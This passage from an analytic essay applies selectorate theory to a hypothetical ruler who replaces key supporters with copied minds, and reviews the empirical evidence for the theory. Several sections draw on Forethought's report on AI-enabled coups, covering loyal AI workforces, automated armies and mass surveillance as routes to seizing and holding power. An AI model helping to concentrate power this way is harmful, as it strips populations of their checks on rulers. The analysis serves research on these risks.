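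### When every copy makes the same decision

Suppose ten human generals each have a one in 20 chance of deserting the ruler in a crisis and decide independently. The chance that at least one deserts is about 40%, and the chance that five or more desert is about one in 16,000. If the ruler replaces them with ten copies of one general who has the same one in 20 chance, and the copies always decide alike, the chance of any desertion falls to 5%, but all ten would desert together.

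Which ruler is safer depends on how many desertions the regime can survive. Copying cuts the risk of collapse from 40% to 5% if any one general could bring the regime down, but makes it about 800 times greater if it would take five. The real difference would be smaller in both cases, because real generals watch one another and join a coup that seems to be winning, and real copies would grow less alike with experience. A ruler with copied generals would still face fewer small betrayals and a greater risk of losing everyone at once.

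Copies would also find it easier to plot. Human plotters have to sound out colleagues who may report them, and nobody wants to join a rebellion that is too small. In Myerson's example, no captain would join a leader who had fewer than about six other supporters against a rival with 30, even for a share of the entire revenue. If one copy of a general decides to rebel, it has good reason to expect that the other copies, given the same information, are making the same decision. So they might not need to send messages that the ruler could intercept.

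A challenger who stole a template would be even more dangerous. The challenger could use the ruler's methods for testing copies to learn how to corrupt them, trying one argument or bribe after another on fresh copies until something worked, and then use it on the whole army at once. Shulman expects the incentive to pirate valuable emulations to be greater than for any program today, so the ruler would have to guard the template closely.

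The natural defence is to use several people as templates. Shulman describes a version of this for treaties between states that distrust each other. Joint teams would include copies from each side, and any member could raise the alarm independently. Messages would have to be short and public so that nobody could hide a code in them. A ruler could put similar mixed teams in charge of the armoury and the data centre, choosing people who disliked one another when they were scanned. The extra templates need not cost much if each can do the others' work. If each has a different speciality, the ruler has to keep all of them content, as with an ordinary coalition.

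### Royal relatives and slave soldiers

Many rulers have relied on people personally tied to them, and of these, relatives are the closest to copies of the ruler. In *Blood is Thicker Than Water*, Kokkonen, Krishnarajan and colleagues studied 27 major European monarchies between 1000 and 1799. They found that children and siblings helped protect monarchs from their own elites and from foreign powers. The effect lasted until the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, when new kinds of armies and more modern states seem to have made family less important. Copies could make personal ties important again because, unlike royal families, they would be numerous enough to staff a modern state.

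Relatives can also want the throne. Kokkonen and Sundell (2014), in *Delivering Stability*, describe a dilemma. Without a successor, the elite has little reason to stay loyal to a ruler who cannot reward them after death, but a successor appointed by the ruler has the means and motive to take over early. They argue that inheritance by the eldest son solves this, because he can wait to inherit. In their data on 961 monarchs in 42 states, fewer lost their thrones where this rule applied. A later book by Kokkonen, Møller and Sundell reports that relatives were more likely to be supportive when the eldest son's succession was not in doubt. The medieval historian Lyon (2023), in *23.10.04, Kokkonen et al., The Politics of Succession*, criticises the book's choice of states but says medievalists hardly needed convincing that kin were central.

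This is encouraging for a ruler who copies a trusted general but discouraging for one who relies on copies of himself. Those copies have no birth order, so nothing marks one of them as the heir. An eldest son also had a reason to wait for the throne, because he expected to outlive his father. A ruler running as software might never die, in which case an heir would gain nothing by waiting.

Slave soldiers are a better comparison for copies of other people. In *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise*, Blaydes and Chaney (2013) compare how long kings in western Europe and sultans in the Islamic world held power. Their reigns were about equally long in the eighth century, but kings later came to rule for longer. European kings raised their armies through local lords, who could bargain with them. Sultans depended less on local notables because they bought slaves from non-Muslim lands and trained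 them as soldiers, called mamluks. Blaydes and Chaney argue that bargaining with the lords constrained kings and made their rule more stable.

If they are right, a ruler who replaces a country's powerful people with dependent outsiders may treat the country worse and still fall sooner. Under selectorate theory, a ruler with so many possible replacements for key supporters should stay in power longer.

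However, the evidence does not settle the cause. Kokkonen, Møller and Sundell also compare Europe with Islamic states but credit Europe's greater stability to inheritance by the eldest son, so there are two explanations for much the same pattern. Lyon notes that imperial China was among the most stable states in history without that rule. Historians also dispute the meaning of "feudalism", and Broadstreet's *feudalism as a contested concept* uses this study as an example of how hard it is for social scientists and historians to work together.

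Egypt shows how buying supporters could go wrong for a ruler. From 1250 to 1517, according to Blaydes, the mamluks ruled the country themselves. They held most of its farmland as a group and granted it temporarily to individual members. A ruler of copies would have a protection that the sultans lacked, because he could pause his supporters or restart them from an earlier state. This would help little if the copies also guarded the machines they ran on.

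## Whether existing supporters or the public could stop it

Moving from 300 essential supporters to three is risky for the ruler, even if having only three would be safe. Until the ruler installs the copies, human officers still command the army and human officials still run the ministries, and many of them could work out that they are about to lose their posts. The public would also be worse off and might revolt.

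### Why supporters resist a smaller coalition

Supporters who are sure of keeping their places may welcome a purge. In the 2008 model's example country of 10,000 people, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith find that supporters are worst off in a coalition of about 377. Below that size, a further cut benefits those who remain, because fewer people share the private goods. Above it, members do better as the coalition grows, because the ruler has to spend more to keep them loyal.

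The invented regime has 300 essential supporters, which is in the range where those who remain after the coalition shrinks are better off. In the taxed version of the example, each of the 300 gets satisfaction of 24.3 in every round. If the coalition shrank to three, those three would get 65.1 each and everybody else 13.3. (These and later figures for the invented regime again come from solving the model's equations.) A supporter would accept that gamble only with a better than 21% chance of being one of the three, but if the ruler chose at random, the chance would be 1%.

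Smaller cuts are no more attractive. If the ruler removed ten of the 300, the other 290 would each gain about 0.01 per round and the ten would each lose 4.8. For a supporter who might be any of the 300, the expected loss would be about 16 times the expected gain.

Supporters who see a purge coming will probably defect to a challenger while they still can. A ruler could try to prevent this by assuring each supporter that they rank near the top, but nobody has reason to believe it, because the ruler would say the same to those about to be purged. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith conclude that a purge has to be over before its victims can respond.

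One example is Saddam Hussein, who became president of Iraq on 16 July 1979. Six days later he gathered the country's leading figures at the ruling party's headquarters, announced that he had discovered a plot, and read out the names of 68 supposed plotters one at a time. Most historians think he invented the plot. Armed guards removed those reluctant to leave, and the regime later executed 22 of the 68. The people still in their seats began to cheer as they realised they had survived.

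Everyone in that room could hope not to hear their own name, but copying would make the victims easier to predict. Once the ruler has a template of a good tax official, every other tax official can see that they are next. The power engineers would have less to fear because no template can do their work. Five of them would remain essential in a much smaller coalition, so they might gain from letting the change happen. The officials' best hope might be to persuade the two people who hold the keys to the copies not to start them, which would stop the replacement.

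### Whether copying could come as a surprise

Much of the work would be hard to hide. The ruler would need scanners, large data centres and enough electricity to run them. Any scanning method now foreseeable would kill a trusted general who was scanned, and the general's colleagues would notice the absence. The ruler would then have to test the copies and give them hundreds of posts. In the invented regime, 24 people work on the scanners and in the data centres, and any of them could warn an old friend in the army.

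But officials could see all this and still misunderstand it. Forethought expects governments to automate their work to improve services and save money, and armies to automate because their rivals do. Copies could be introduced for similar reasons, first as assistants who draft orders and check accounts. Officials might welcome the help and teach the copies whatever the template did not know. The ruler could later remove the officials with a single order, long after the expensive and visible work was finished.

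The ruler also doesn't need to surprise everyone. Saddam needed to be sure only of the guards at one meeting. If copies already commanded the troops around the capital, officials in the tax office and the courts could learn the whole plan and still be unable to stop it. The ruler would therefore have reason to fill the 110 army posts with copies first, and the officers in those posts would have to act before they were replaced.

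Existing supporters might also have little time to respond. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could produce a century's worth of technical progress in a decade while people still thought, met and made decisions at their usual speed. It compares this to living through the years from 1925 to 2025 while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Officers might notice every step and still fail to agree on a response. But a ruler who rushed would also have less time to test whether the copies were loyal.

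### Replacing soldiers and officials with loyal machines

Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups gives the most developed account of such a transition. It covers AI systems rather than copied people, but the ruler faces the same problem. Its scenarios show how a leader could acquire a loyal workforce before anyone had planned a coup. In one, a country threatened by a rival rushes to buy robot soldiers. The head of state insists that they obey the commander-in-chief, and the developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state without specifying which takes priority.

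In another scenario, a popular president openly announces that AI systems that prioritize presidential orders will take over work throughout the government. The press objects and officials resign, but the courts allow the plan to proceed. The resignations do little to stop it because they open up posts that the president wanted to fill with AI.

Forethought points out that automation would weaken two ordinary defences against a coup. Soldiers and officials can refuse illegal orders, and other workers can strike, but refusing or striking would achieve little if machines could replace them. Automation would also make it easier to raise a private army. This has always been slow and conspicuous because it takes many people, whereas automated factories could build weapons quickly with hardly anyone knowing.

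People other than the ruler could also have these advantages. Forethought also lists military officials and the heads of AI companies among those most likely to stage a coup. A general who learned of the plan to copy key supporters might obtain copies first and use them to overthrow the ruler who built the scanners.

The account has other limits. It depends on AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons and planning strategy. In April 2025, Forethought described such AI as far beyond the systems of the time. Forethought also expects armies to be cautious and developers to face pressure to make AI systems obey the law. Its scenarios show that the steps of a coup could fit together, but because they are invented, they provide little evidence about how likely a coup is.

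Copied people might also be less useful for a coup than AI built to obey. A general who would refuse to fire on a crowd would probably still refuse as a copy, and would remember years of friendship with the officers being replaced. The ruler could look for someone more obedient to copy, but if he misjudged that person, every copy could refuse at once. Copied officers would also need somebody or something to carry out their orders, and if the ruler kept human soldiers, they could still decide not to shoot.

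### When people would revolt

The 2008 model adds a third player, a revolutionary who asks the public to overthrow the whole regime and promises to rule with the support of half the population. Public goods make people more content, but some of them, such as a free press, also help people organise. In the model, a revolt's chance of success therefore rises with the units of public goods, g:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^((270 − g)/60))

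With 270 units of public goods, a revolt has an even chance of success. (All numbers in this example are illustrative.) People rebel if the chance of success multiplied by the satisfaction they would gain from it is more than 7, the amount of satisfaction they lose by rebelling.

In the taxed example, a successful revolution would be worth about 50.4 to a rebel, counting the present round and all later ones. This assumes that the revolutionary keeps a promise to rule democratically, though Bueno de Mesquita and Smith acknowledge that many do not. Living under the present ruler is worth 2√g. The next table applies the condition to the coalition sizes used earlier.

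| Essential supporters (W) | Units of public goods | Chance that a revolt succeeds | Gain if it succeeds | Chance × gain | Would people rebel? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 611 | Nearly 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 | No |
| 300 | 384 | 87% | 11.2 | 9.8 | Yes |
| 30 | 224 | 32% | 20.5 | 6.5 | No |
| 3 | 176 | 17% | 23.9 | 4.1 | No |

People have almost nothing to gain from revolting against a ruler with 5,000 essential supporters, though such a ruler could hardly survive a revolt. They have far more to gain if the ruler has only three, but they would probably fail. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith find that revolt endangers rulers who have between 39 and 662 essential supporters.

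If copies supplied all the revenue and the ruler had three essential supporters, the public would get only two units and a revolt would have about a 1% chance. By moving from 300 supporters to three, the ruler would leave the dangerous range whether or not people still paid taxes. (Keeping the taxes as well as 100,000 crowns of the copies' earnings would make revolt tempting again, because rebels would have more to share out, and this ruler would have to cut public goods from 198 units to about 160 to be safe.)

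The formula is crude because it combines clinics with newspapers. A real ruler could close the newspapers and keep the clinics, which would make a revolt harder to organise but would not make people much poorer. The 17% chance could then be too high. It could also be too low if people had other ways to organise, such as through churches or family networks.

### The way from 300 supporters to three

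A ruler inside the dangerous range can prevent a revolt by either raising or cutting public goods. Raising them until people are content takes about 465 units in the example, while cutting them until a revolt is too likely to fail means providing about 233. The ruler with 300 essential supporters would keep about 16,400 crowns per round by cutting and 11,650 by raising. Cutting is more profitable for a ruler whose coalition is smaller than 494. It also makes supporters more dependent on private goods, so they have more to lose by defecting.

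This changes the earlier estimate of what the public would lose. If revolt is a real threat, the ruler with 300 supporters will already have cut public goods from 384 units to 233. Replacing the supporters with copies would then reduce public goods only to 176, a loss of 57 units instead of 208. The public would lose more if the coalition had started with just over 494 supporters, because the ruler would have been providing about 465 units to keep people content.

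The public might also have no reason to object until it was too late. As the coalition shrank from 300 supporters to 39, the ruler would keep public goods at 233 units, the most the public could have without revolt becoming worthwhile. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith note that people outside the coalition have no reason to resist a purge in this range, because their lives do not change. Public goods would fall again only once the coalition had fewer than 39 supporters, and each further cut would make a revolt less likely to succeed.

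The threat of revolt even makes supporters slightly less opposed to a purge. With public goods cut to 233 units, each of the 300 supporters gets satisfaction of 22.2 per round instead of 24.3, so they have less to lose. They would accept a purge if they had a 17% chance of being among the last three, down from 21%, but a random choice would give them only a 1% chance.

All of this assumes that people judge the ruler by what they receive now. If they knew that copies would soon let the ruler cut public goods to 176 units, the present regime would be worth less to them. For a public now getting 233 units, the expected gain from revolt would rise from 7 to about 7.7, which is more than they would lose by revolting. A warning from one of the technicians could therefore start a revolt the ruler thought had been prevented. People would be in the strongest position if they acted before the copies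 arrived, but they would then have to risk their lives over a loss they had not yet suffered.

### How threatened rulers behave

Supporters and the public push a ruler in opposite directions. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, tested this with data on 162 countries. They estimated the risk of a coup or a revolution in each country and year from conditions such as recent protests, economic growth and the leader's health. They then checked whether the winning coalition grew or shrank over the following two years, using an index of coalition size from 0 to 1.

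Rulers tended to enlarge the coalition when the risk of revolution was high and to shrink it when the risk of a coup was high, but both effects were small. A ten-percentage-point increase in the risk of revolution was associated with a rise of about 0.014 in the index of coalition size, and the same increase in coup risk with a fall of about 0.039. Coalition size changed most unpredictably in countries with medium-sized coalitions. When both threats were high, the ruler had to guess which was worse.

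The risk estimates are the weakest part of the study. Apart from fixed differences between countries, the conditions explain less than a tenth of the variation in whether coups and revolutions happen. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith reply that this is what the theory predicts, because rulers see danger coming and prevent it. That may be true, but it makes the theory harder to test, because the conditions would also predict coups and revolutions poorly if the theory were wrong.

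If the pattern holds, officials who heard of a plan to copy key supporters would have more reason to stage a coup, and the greater risk of a coup would give the ruler more reason to remove those officials quickly. In the past, a ruler who also feared a revolution might have had to offer the public more influence. Copies could make such concessions unnecessary if they were willing to put down a revolt.

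The outcome of a revolt usually depends on whether the ruler's armed supporters are willing to defend him. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith quote the strategist Edward Luttwak's view that modern weapons will defeat any crowd, and that strikers will run out of food and fuel before the army does. Crowds succeed when the army declines to save the ruler, as when Egypt's generals let Hosni Mubarak fall in 2011. In 2019, the ruling elites of Algeria and Sudan removed their presidents after weeks of protest.

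Officials who expect copies to replace them would have little reason to defend the ruler, and might side with the public, hoping to keep their posts under a new government. This alliance is probably the most serious obstacle to the transition to copies, because it could combine the officials' weapons with the public's numbers. It would be much harder to form once copies commanded the troops, since the dismissed officers would bring only their experience.

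Supporters also tend to act against a ruler who is dying and can no longer promise them a future. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue that Robert Mugabe kept the loyalty of Zimbabwe's army and elite through economic collapse, but lost it when his health declined and they feared his wife would succeed him. If a ruler could continue as an emulation, supporters might lose this opportunity, provided they believed the emulation would honour the ruler's promises.

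### A watcher for every resident

In the model, a ruler can make organising harder only by cutting public goods. Copies would also make surveillance an option. Shulman points out that a state able to copy loyal emulations could observe people in extraordinary detail, because there might be one such copy for each of the other residents. A ruler could then keep the roads and clinics that raise tax revenue, and even allow people to meet, while learning about any plan to revolt as soon as two people discussed it.

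According to Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright, in *How Technology Strengthens Autocracy*, East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had almost 100,000 regular employees by 1989 in a country of about 16 million, or about one for every 160 people. Some accounts add between 500,000 and two million informants, which would mean one watcher for every eight to 27 people. By comparison, Shulman's state would have a full-time watcher for each person, and none of the watchers would be a neighbour with doubts about the regime.

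The East German regime watched its public closely but still collapsed in 1989 after mass protests. Knowing who opposes the government is of limited use if there are too many opponents and nobody will shoot them. Copies would therefore strengthen a ruler most if they both watched the public and commanded the troops.

In *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?*, published on Overcoming Bias, Hanson doubts that new technology would add much to the methods rulers already have. He thinks people could easily evade AI listeners less capable than humans by talking more indirectly, and that even reading an emulation's surface thoughts would be only a modest improvement on hearing what it said. The argument about indirect talk is weaker when the listeners are copies of people, because a copy of an experienced detective would understand a hint as well as the detective did.

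A ruler might not need copies to monitor the public. *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged* (Schneier on Security, 2026) predicts that AI systems will soon be able to track everything people do in public and much of what they do in private. Such systems could detect an offence, add it to the person's government record and alert the authorities immediately. Using a copied human mind to watch each resident would be expensive, since each copy could be earning money for the ruler instead.

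During the transition, however, the ruler would not need to watch everyone. The 300 officials are the people most able to stop it, and 300 copies could watch one each. The ruler could assign these watchers before replacing anyone and explain them as protection against foreign spies. Officials who meant to resist would then have to agree on a plan before the first copies started work, when the danger was still easy to dismiss.

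## How well the theory is supported, and how far it can be stretched

The figures for the invented regime, including the fall from 384 units of public goods to 176, come from solving equations. Only evidence about real rulers can show whether to believe those equations. Political scientists have gathered a good deal of this evidence since 2003 but still disagree about how much it supports the theory. None of it compares a ruler who has 300 essential supporters with one who has three.

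### Measuring a winning coalition

Dictators do not publish lists of the people who could bring them down, so the theorists estimated W from a country's institutions. In their index, a country gets one point for each of these conditions:

- The regime is not military.
- The chief executive did not inherit the office or win it in a rigged, unopposed election.
- People from outside a ruling family can reach the office.
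- The country has a competitive party system.

Dividing the total by four gives a score of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The measure of the selectorate (S) is even rougher. It has only three possible values, which depend on how the country selects its legislature.

Some of the resulting scores are impossible. The winning coalition (W) is by definition part of the selectorate (S), but *Ethnic winning coalitions and the political economy of aid* (Bormann, Eichenauer and Hug, 2016) found that W was larger than S in 1,513 of the 12,459 observations, about 12%. The index also makes few distinctions among democracies. *Building Blocks of Politics*, an online overview of the theory, notes that the data used in 2003 did not separate different parliamentary systems, although the theory implies that they require coalitions of different sizes.

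In the theory, the ratio of the winning coalition to the selectorate (W/S) determines how much a defector has to fear. But W and W/S have a correlation of 0.99 in the theorists' data, so they are practically the same variable and the data cannot show whether a larger selectorate makes supporters cheaper to keep. The earlier result that a few dozen spare templates would save the ruler most of the cost of loyalty depends on that effect.

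### The dispute over democracy

The first results were impressive. According to *The Logic of Political Survival*, people in countries with the largest coalitions lived almost 13.5 years longer than people in countries with the smallest, and illiteracy was 20% to 40% lower. But countries with large coalitions are mostly democracies and mostly richer, so the theorists tried to control for both. They concluded that coalition size mattered more than democracy.

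Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, prove that the theorists' method gives the same estimate for W, the size of the winning coalition, as leaving democracy out of the regression altogether. When two causes rise and fall together, an ordinary regression estimates the effect of each using only the variation that the other cannot explain. The theorists instead removed from their democracy variable everything that W could account for, then put the remainder into the regression. This attributed to W everything the two had in common.

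The results for savings show how much difference this can make. Moving from the smallest coalition to the largest appeared to raise the savings rate by 12.6 points. But the theorists had treated income in the same way as democracy, which added 23.0 points to W's estimated effect that were actually due to income. Their treatment of democracy lowered the estimate by 7.8 points. Correcting both mistakes gives 12.6 − 23.0 + 7.8, or −2.6 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

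The table below shows how four outcomes differ between the smallest and largest coalitions. The spending figures come from 2,373 observations and the savings figures from 3,942.

| Outcome | Original estimate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Government spending, as a share of national income | 2.3 points higher | 4.5 points lower |
| Savings rate | 12.6 points higher | No clear difference |
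| Life expectancy | Almost 13.5 years longer | Less than 3.4 years longer |
| Illiteracy | 20% to 40% lower | Roughly 7% to 13% lower |

Clarke and Stone re-estimated 70 results, of which 28 were no longer significant and five became significant in the opposite direction. The original method had exaggerated the effect of coalition size in 64 of the 70. A few results, such as those for trade and the number of doctors, held up or became stronger. Clarke and Stone also tried a different measure of W/S, which supported the theory in only two of 29 tests.

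The theorists accepted the statistical criticism. *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2008) reports new tests that use a corrected method and control for the elements of democracy that are not part of W. Coalition size had a statistically significant effect in the predicted direction on 28 of 31 public and private goods. For 25 of the 31, it explained more of the variation than those other elements did. These counts are good evidence for the direction of the effect, but a statistically significant effect can still be small.

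The statistical dispute reflects a disagreement about whether to control for democracy at all. The theorists argued that democracy is partly a result of coalition size. If so, comparing only equally democratic countries could hide some of a large coalition's effect. Clarke and Stone reply that an ordinary regression can handle this, and that researchers who think democracy doesn't belong in the comparison should say so and leave it out.

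For a ruler with copies, the comparison that controls for democracy is more useful, because a dictator who replaces 300 officials with copies of three people does not make the country any more or less democratic. The relevant evidence is therefore about the effect of coalition size at a fixed level of democracy, and this is the part that weakened most when Clarke and Stone corrected the analysis.

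Better regressions would not help much if the index measured the wrong thing. Critics often cite Ryan Kennedy's 2009 article on the theory's empirical support on this point, in which he questioned the indicators more generally.

### Dictatorships that build schools

Any effect of coalition size across all countries might only reflect the difference between democracies and dictatorships. A ruler who copies supporters may already be a dictator, so we also need to know whether coalition size explains differences among dictatorships. The political scientists Mary Gallagher and Jonathan Hanson doubt that it does.

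Selectorate theory predicts that all communist countries will resemble North Korea, where a narrow elite represses the population and does little for its welfare. Gallagher and Hanson (2013) point out in *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory* that China and Vietnam have also been repressive, but their economies grew quickly and poverty fell sharply. The researchers attribute part of the failed prediction to the model's treatment of public goods as a single quantity, which means a ruler in the model can't build schools while closing newspapers.

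*Winning Coalition Size and Economic Performance* (Hanson and Gallagher 2012) uses cases from East Asia to test the theory's assumption that all supporters have the same tastes. China drastically changed its economic policy in 1978 and Vietnam in 1986, but W and S, as the theorists measured them, did not change to match. Taiwan and South Korea developed rapidly under coalitions that were arguably no larger than those of their communist neighbours. In both, land reform had removed the old rural elite, and the government worked closely with private business. In North Korea, the officials responsible for economic reform also ran the central plan. Hanson and Gallagher conclude that the results depended on who belonged to the coalition and what they wanted.

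*Power Tool or Dull Blade?* (2015) raises the more basic objection that many dictatorships have no meaningful rules for replacing the ruler. Without such rules, it is unclear who the selectorate and the winning coalition are. The article calls the theory "a blunt instrument" for understanding authoritarian rule.

Selectorate theory describes averages, so a few successful dictatorships do not disprove it. But Gallagher and Hanson cite research which found that both the best and the worst economic performances occur under authoritarian governments. If small coalitions produce such different results, their average is a poor guide to what any one ruler will do.

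East Asia's successes are only mildly reassuring about rulers who copy their key supporters, because business owners in Taiwan and South Korea gained when the economy grew, and copies who owned no property would not.

### Asking experts who keeps a regime in power

Researchers have since tried to measure coalitions more directly. Bormann and colleagues measure the winning coalition as the combined population share of every ethnic group represented in the government. This gives a continuous measure in which W can never be larger than S. But it greatly overstates the size of a dictator's coalition if the 300 people the dictator needs come from an ethnic group of a million.

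Knutsen, Dahlum and colleagues (2025), in *Behind the Throne*, asked about 1,000 country experts which groups kept each regime in power. The data cover about 2,000 regimes between 1789 and 2020. The experts rated the size of each regime's support on a five-step scale, from about 1% of the population or less to more than 30%. A statistical model combined their answers into scores from about −4 to +3.

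Democracies average 1.4 on this scale and autocracies −0.6, as selectorate theory predicts. But autocracies vary a great deal, and their institutions explain only part of the variation. Dominant-party regimes generally have broader support than military regimes, yet more than a tenth of military-regime observations score above the dominant-party median. An index that infers coalition size from institutions will therefore often be wrong about dictatorships.

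China in the 2000s scores about 1.7, slightly above the median democracy. If the experts are right, China's growth is much less of a problem for selectorate theory than Gallagher and Hanson suggest, because a regime with broad support has reason to provide public goods. However, the experts judged who supports the regime, not who can remove its leader. A group counts if losing its support would make the regime substantially more likely to fall, which is a weaker condition than being essential. Experts might also have assumed that a government that served many people must depend on them, in which case the score would partly result from China's policies.

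The theorists have also built a new index, using data from V-Dem, the research project through which Knutsen and colleagues collected theirs. *A new indicator of coalition size* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2022) compares it with eight common measures of regime type to see which best accounts for 30 measures of what governments provide. The new index generally did best, including among non-democracies alone. This is the most direct answer to the doubts about dictatorships, but the theorists ran the test themselves, and an index can outperform the others without predicting very accurately.

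A study summarised by GSDRC, a research service on governance and development, found that regimes with small coalitions generally cut public goods as they consolidated power, while those with large coalitions generally increased them. The exception was public health, which regimes with large coalitions did not increase. The regressions on oil and aid similarly supported the theory better on civil liberties than on health.

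The evidence on survival is harder to interpret. The theory predicts that leaders last longest with a small coalition and a large selectorate, but Kiflemariam and Knutsen (2026), in *Coalitions of Regime Supporters and Regime Survival*, report that regimes last longer with larger coalitions, even among autocracies. Both could be true, because democracies often replace their leaders and keep the system, while a dictator may rule for 30 years and leave a regime that soon collapses. They also found that larger coalitions made popular uprisings less likely to end a regime but had no clear effect on coups.

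Regimes with more varied supporters also tended to last longer. An otherwise average regime supported by a single social group had about a 10% chance of breaking down in the following year, compared with less than 4% for one supported by ten or more groups. At those rates, fewer than half of the single-group regimes would last seven years, compared with about three quarters of the others. A government staffed with copies of three people would have very little variety. However, "social groups" here means categories such as army officers and urban workers, and nobody knows whether a set of copies of one person would behave like such a group.

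The theory's best-supported claim is that governments with larger coalitions tend to provide more public goods. There is moderate evidence for the same pattern among dictatorships. The size of the effect is uncertain, but it is probably much smaller than the theorists first reported.

### Two laboratory experiments

Countries with large coalitions also differ from others in wealth, history and much else, but in a laboratory, the experimenter can change only the rule for choosing a leader.

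In *An Experimental Test of Selectorate Theory*, Bausch (2014) had participants play under democratic or autocratic rules, with a leader deciding how to use the group's resources. Leaders invested more in public goods under the democratic rules, and citizens were better off on average. Autocratic leaders earned more than democratic ones. Bausch also expected democratic groups to organise better for conflict because they could use their members' skills more fully. They seemed somewhat better organised but won no more often.

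The second experiment, *Coalition Formation and Selectorate Theory* (Bausch 2015), looked at how leaders keep a coalition together. Each leader played a game against other groups and divided the winnings within their own group. The members then decided whether to keep the leader. Leaders who needed a large coalition relied heavily on public goods, while those who needed a small one were more likely to reward particular people.

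Members who had supported a small-coalition leader received more private goods in later rounds than those who had not. Supporting a large-coalition leader brought no such advantage. These results test the theory's explanation of loyalty, that supporters of a small-coalition ruler stay loyal to keep their privileges. The cross-national data can hardly test that explanation, because W and W/S are almost identical in them.

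Small-coalition leaders also increased their own earnings as the game went on. Bausch suggests that they narrowed their coalitions once they had consolidated power. If rulers who copied their supporters did the same, their first-year behaviour could give a misleadingly favourable impression.

The experiments support the theory's reasoning better than they support predictions about countries. Participants play for modest sums and go home afterwards, and a laboratory leader cannot arrest anyone or copy a loyal participant.

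### Leopold II in Belgium and the Congo

The theorists treat Leopold II's reign as a kind of controlled comparison, because it brought reform to Belgium and terror to the Congo. They argue that his character alone cannot explain the difference, since the same man ruled both places.

But Leopold had less power in Belgium than in the Congo, which he could treat as his property. In Belgium he was a constitutional monarch who had inherited the throne and could expect to keep it for life, and the laws were made by ministers who needed a majority in parliament. The Belgian reforms are therefore better evidence about the coalition those ministers needed than about what Leopold would do to keep his own position.

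The timing of the reforms also complicates the comparison. Parliament restricted child labour in 1889, but until the constitutional reform of 1893 only about 137,000 men could vote, or roughly one Belgian in 45. This doesn't contradict the theory, because a coalition drawn from 137,000 voters is still much larger than the 200 or so Europeans Leopold relied on in the Congo. But it suggests that something besides the number of voters was pushing Belgium towards reform. Workers' unrest is an obvious candidate, and a general strike also preceded the extension of the vote.

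Leopold's income also differed. He took rubber and ivory from the Congo by force, so he had free resources there as well as a small coalition, and the comparison cannot separate their effects.

After an international outcry, the Belgian state took over the Congo in 1908, which put the colony under a government that answered to a large electorate. The worst abuses declined, but forced labour continued for decades, and the Congolese had no vote in Belgian elections. A large coalition does little for people outside it if the government can give its voters roads and courts without giving them to everyone else. A ruler with copied supporters could similarly treat a capital city well and a distant province very badly.

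### From people to copies

Selectorate theory is sometimes applied to new kinds of organisation. In the talk published by Growth Lab, Bueno de Mesquita extends it to corporations, where the shareholders are the selectorate. Companies offer a partial precedent for copies because votes belong to shares, so someone who owns 60% of the shares can usually appoint the board alone, however many other shareholders there are. The precedent is only partial because copies, unlike shares, would have opinions of their own.

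A larger problem is that the existing measures could not detect a coalition shrinking because copies had replaced its members. If a ruler replaced 300 essential officials with copies of three people, the four conditions in the original index might not change, so the country's score could stay the same. The score could even rise. If army officers had been running the country and the ruler replaced them with copies under civilian control, the country would gain the point for not being a military regime. In a country of ten million, 1% of the population is 100,000 people, so the expert survey would put coalitions of 300 and three in the same lowest category.

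Extending the cross-national results to such small coalitions in a straight line would give a very different answer from the model's. Suppose the index measured the share of residents who are essential. In the example country of 10,000 people, going from 300 supporters to three would lower the index by about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. This would shorten life expectancy by about five months by the theorists' original estimate, and by little more than one month by the corrected estimate. The model instead predicts that public goods would fall by more than half, because its curve is steep where coalitions are very small. We cannot use the data to tell coalition sizes apart in that range.

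Every ruler in the data also governed through people, including many who were not essential but could still soften an order or talk to outsiders. Leopold's secrecy failed partly because Edmund Morel, a shipping clerk, noticed that ships arriving from the Congo with rubber and ivory went back carrying mostly guns and ammunition. A state run by copies could lose this restraint, so the historical record may understate the danger.

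The evidence may also overstate the effect. Many dictatorships with small coalitions are poor, have recently been at war or appoint incompetent officials, and any of these could explain bad hospitals. A ruler with copies of an excellent administrator might run the hospitals better, even while spending less on them. Slave soldiers and royal relatives are closer comparisons to copied supporters, but historians cannot isolate the effect of dependence on the ruler there either.

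A comparison between countries also may not predict what happens when one country's coalition shrinks, just as Rosenberg's comparison did not predict what happened when one country's oil revenue rose. If educated populations force their rulers to answer to more people, countries with large coalitions will have better schools even if the coalitions did nothing to create them. In that case, shrinking the coalition would not make the schools worse.

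Changes over time within countries would be better evidence, and Knutsen and colleagues find that coalition size varies about as much within countries as between them. But more of the variation within countries comes from one regime replacing another than from changes within a regime. A revolution or coup often brings new policies, new enemies and a damaged economy as well as a new coalition. A ruler who quietly replaced officials with copies would shrink the coalition without these other changes, and might keep the same policies for years out of habit. Existing schools and roads would also take time to decay, so a correct prediction could look wrong at first.

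Part of the question could be tested now by repeating Bausch's second design with some participants controlling several votes each, as though they were templates, and another participant able to suspend those votes. If leaders paid according to the number of votes, that would support the head count. Paying the participants who cast the votes would support the template count, and paying the one who could suspend them would support the controller count. Because all the participants would be human, the experiment could not show what a copy would accept in return for its loyalty.

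## Whether a ruler free of supporters would choose to be predatory

Even if selectorate theory is right about how much money a ruler can keep, it doesn't predict what the ruler will do with it. When copies supply all the revenue in the example, a ruler with three essential supporters keeps 74,600 of every 100,000 crowns. The ruler could put that money in a foreign bank account or spend it on clinics, and would stay in office either way.

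Bueno de Mesquita and Smith acknowledge this in the Growth Lab talk. They assume leaders want to stay in power, but add that a leader may want power in order to carry out policies, which requires staying in office. A ruler who wanted to end poverty would therefore want to need few supporters for the same reason as a ruler who wanted palaces, because it would leave more money to spend.

### The best and worst a ruler could do

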